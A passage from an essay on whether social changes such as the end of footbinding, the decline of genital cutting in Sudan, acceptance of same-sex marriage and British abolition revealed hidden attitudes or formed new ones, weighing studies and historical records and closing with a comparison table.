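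Footbinding lasted about a thousand years and then disappeared from many places within a generation. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, where 99 percent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. Reformers had explained the advantages of natural feet and told people that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet. They also formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

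If Mackie is right, parents needed to know what other families would do, and they could not have learned this from a list of private attitudes. The second half of the pledge gave them that assurance. The reformers' arguments may also have changed some minds. We know little about what mothers had privately thought, because educated men wrote most of the surviving accounts.

Mackie also described beliefs that people can't safely test. If parents believe that an uncut girl will harm her future babies, none of them will leave a daughter uncut to find out. As with the villagers' story about infertility, parents could correct this belief by learning medical facts, but not by learning their neighbors' attitudes.

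The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued instead, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), that footbinding kept young girls sitting still at work such as spinning and weaving, and that it declined when factory-made thread and cloth made that work less valuable. If they are right, some families may have abandoned the custom because it was no longer profitable, and come to disapprove of it later.

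*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, tests Mackie's account of genital cutting directly. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2015. The paper starts with a simple model in which a marriage succeeds only if both families have the same practice. Suppose a successful marriage is worth 10 units to a family and cutting a daughter takes away 4. If a share p of families cut, a family that cuts can expect 10p − 4 units and one that doesn't can expect 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.7. Above 70 percent, every family does better by cutting, and below it, every family does better by not cutting, so the model predicts that nearly all families in a community will cut or nearly none will.

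The researchers checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They gathered evidence from the girls rather than their parents, who might tell an interviewer what they thought he wanted to hear. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and it stays on her toenails for weeks. Photographers photographed the feet of girls starting school, and doctors asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

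Only one community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. The others were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't. Families might still have coordinated in separate groups within each community, so Efferson and colleagues also measured 2,260 adults' attitudes with an implicit association test, which recorded how readily each person linked drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one, centered near neutral.

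These results count against a simple trap in which everyone cuts because everyone else does. Marriage prospects may still matter, since some families in every community said they would refuse a match because of the other family's practice. The trap may also work differently elsewhere. In Senegal and Gambia, the anthropologist Bettina Shell-Duncan and her co-authors reported in 2011 that being cut helped a young woman gain acceptance among older women, whether or not it helped her marry.

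Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* describes another possibility, in which one household would stop cutting once 50 percent of the community had stopped and another only at 70 percent. As in Granovetter's crowd, a community could then settle at almost any rate, with some families waiting for others to stop and some continuing regardless of what others did. Public declarations against cutting may therefore mostly attract families already inclined to stop, the University of Zurich explains on its website, and have little effect on those with their own reasons for continuing. But the Sudanese study did not compare programs, and Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that it couldn't show which work better.

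*The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, summarizes a later experiment that did change attitudes. People in 122 Sudanese communities watched one of four 90-minute films about an extended family. In three of the films, relatives argued about whether to cut the girls, and one of those three covered health, religion and femininity as well as marriage. A week later, on a scale from −2 to 2, attitudes toward uncut girls had improved by about 0.11 points more among people assigned to that film than among those assigned to the film without the argument. The films gave viewers no figures about what their neighbors thought, so disclosure in the strict sense can't explain the change, though seeing a family argue may have suggested to viewers that other people had doubts.

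Some disclosure would probably still be useful in Gezira, because a family may not know which of its neighbors have cut their daughters. It would help families that were waiting for others to join them in giving up cutting, but would not by itself persuade those that sincerely valued the practice.

### Same-sex marriage

Ross and Wang suggest that Kuran's theory could also apply to the rapid rise in support for same-sex marriage. Gallup found that support in the United States rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. If millions of people had secretly supported it in 1996, they would have had good reason to hide it.

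Hidden support was probably not the main reason same-sex marriage gained acceptance. Between 1998 and 2012, voters in more than 30 states banned it by secret ballot, many by large margins. In Maine, about 47 percent voted for same-sex marriage in 2009 and about 53 percent in 2012. The electorates differed, since more people voted in 2012, a presidential election year, but if a large majority had privately supported same-sex marriage in 2009, it should have won the first vote.

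Hidden opposition to same-sex marriage doesn't explain the later figures either. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk used a list experiment in 2013 and found no sign that polls overstated support overall. In the same year, 14 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analyzed surveys from 1988 to 2010 and found that most of the rise in support came from changes within generations, not from younger generations replacing older ones.

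Many Americans also underestimated support for same-sex marriage. In a survey the Public Religion Research Institute published in 2014, 53 percent supported it, but only about a third of people knew that most Americans did, and about half thought that most opposed it. Disclosing the level of support then might have encouraged some supporters to speak, but much of the change in attitudes had already happened.

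The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationally in June 2015. They reported in 2017 that after the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate experiment before the ruling, reading that a favorable decision was likely had shifted both people's own attitudes and their perception of others' support. The survey suggests that few people's attitudes depended on what they thought the country believed, at least over a few months.

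Eugene Ofosu and his co-authors reached a different result in 2019. They used about a million responses from visitors to a website over 12 years, including self-reported feelings toward gay people and scores on an implicit association test. Bias was already falling before states legalized same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterwards. But in states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose after the national ruling.

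The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Tankard and Paluck followed the same people for months, while Ofosu and his co-authors compared different volunteers over years. Residents may also learn what people near them think from their own state's law, but see a distant court's ruling as an imposition. However, states probably legalized same-sex marriage when opinion there was already moving quickly, so the faster fall in bias might have happened without the laws.

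In the 2013 Pew survey, the most common reason people gave for changing their minds was that they knew someone who was gay. Coming out also reveals something private, but it is a fact about a person's own life rather than his opinion of a norm. Someone with full information in 1996 would have known which of her friends and relatives were gay and how the law was harming them. Knowing this might have changed her mind without any information about her neighbors' attitudes, although knowing that a brother is gay may have less effect than spending ten years with him and his partner.

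### The abolition of slavery

Whether a majority secretly opposed slavery depends on whom we count. In Jamaica in the early 1830s, about 300,000 enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else. Many hid their opposition from their owners, who could whip or sell them. An extrapolator who counted everyone equally would have found a large majority against slavery. But telling the enslaved about this majority would hardly have freed them, because they already knew what one another thought, and the owners had weapons and the backing of the law.

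There is little sign that many free people in Britain privately opposed the slave trade in the mid-18th century. John Newton captained a slave ship until 1754. In a memoir published in 1764, he wrote that he had never had any scruple about whether the trade was lawful. He had little reason to lie, since hardly anyone was campaigning against it yet. In 1788, after the campaign had begun, he published a pamphlet condemning the trade and confessing his part in it.

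In *Moral Capital* (2006), however, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown shows that many Britons had expressed distaste for slavery for decades before anyone organized against it. Their opinion was already public, so revealing it would have changed little. They did not yet think that they could or should end slavery.

Facts about the trade helped to change that. In 1785, Thomas Clarkson entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted to win the prize, but what he read horrified him so much that he devoted his life to abolition. He and other campaigners interviewed sailors and circulated a diagram showing how tightly captives could be packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. In 1792, Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Each petition was meant to persuade Parliament, but it also showed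 its signers how many others agreed.

Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the law that ended slavery in most British colonies. Slave owners and their allies sat in Parliament, and few of the people who signed petitions could vote. The delay is therefore a poor guide to how long it took to change people's minds.

Some slave owners did privately object to slavery. Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, admitted in a 1773 letter that he could not justify owning slaves, but said living without them would be inconvenient. Learning that other Virginians agreed would not have reduced that inconvenience. In Kuran's terms, he stood to lose intrinsic utility as well as reputation. The southern states gave up slavery only after losing a civil war, so the end of American slavery was not a norm cascade either.

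An idealized Newton would have known from the start what the slave trade did to its captives. The real Newton had seen much of it, which suggests that he needed to imagine it differently or hear someone question it. Brandt's vivid exposure to the facts might have achieved this, but a survey of other captains would probably have confirmed that they shared his views.

### Records and memories

Historians have to infer private attitudes toward slavery and footbinding from letters, diaries and petitions. People who could write were rarely typical, and the women and enslaved people who suffered most left the fewest records. Opinion polls only became common in the 1930s, and fear could affect people's answers. Tokes notes that Hungarian pollsters avoided politically sensitive questions until 1985, so earlier surveys may miss the opinions that matter most.

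Asking people afterwards what they used to think is risky because they tend to remember always having held their present views. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman persuaded high school students to change their minds about busing pupils to integrate schools. When the students tried to recall their original answers, many remembered them as closer to their new opinion. The political scientist Gregory Markus found a similar pattern among Americans who had stated their political attitudes in 1973 and tried to recall them in 1982. Their memories matched their current attitudes better than their original answers.

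People also misremember what they expected. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues in its abstract that a revolution that looked unlikely beforehand can look inevitable once it has exposed hidden conflicts.

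Some people also have a reason to lie. Kuran points out that after a revolution, those who were content with the old regime may claim to have opposed it all along. Honest mistakes and lies both make a change look more like the revelation of existing attitudes than it was. In the group of 100 described earlier, 20 of the 90 opponents had once sincerely accepted the norm. If those 20 all remembered always opposing it, a historian who relied on interviews would find no newly formed attitudes.

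The most useful evidence therefore comes from before the change, or from surveys that question the same people more than once. This evidence is strongest for same-sex marriage and weakest for footbinding. The table ranks the cases by how much the public change revealed existing private attitudes and how much it depended on newly formed ones. The entries are rough judgments that better records could change.

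| Case | Hidden attitudes revealed | Attitudes newly formed | Would learning others' private attitudes have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe, 1989 | Many, though fewer in Hungary | Some, many of them in the few years before | Largely for opinions, but not for protest while people feared Soviet troops |
| Footbinding in China | Unknown | Probably some | Probably not, if families needed assurance about marriage |
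| Genital cutting in Sudan (still practiced) | Possibly some | Some, after the films | Only for families waiting for others |
| Same-sex marriage in the United States | Few | Many | No |
| Abolition in Britain | Few among free people | Many | No |
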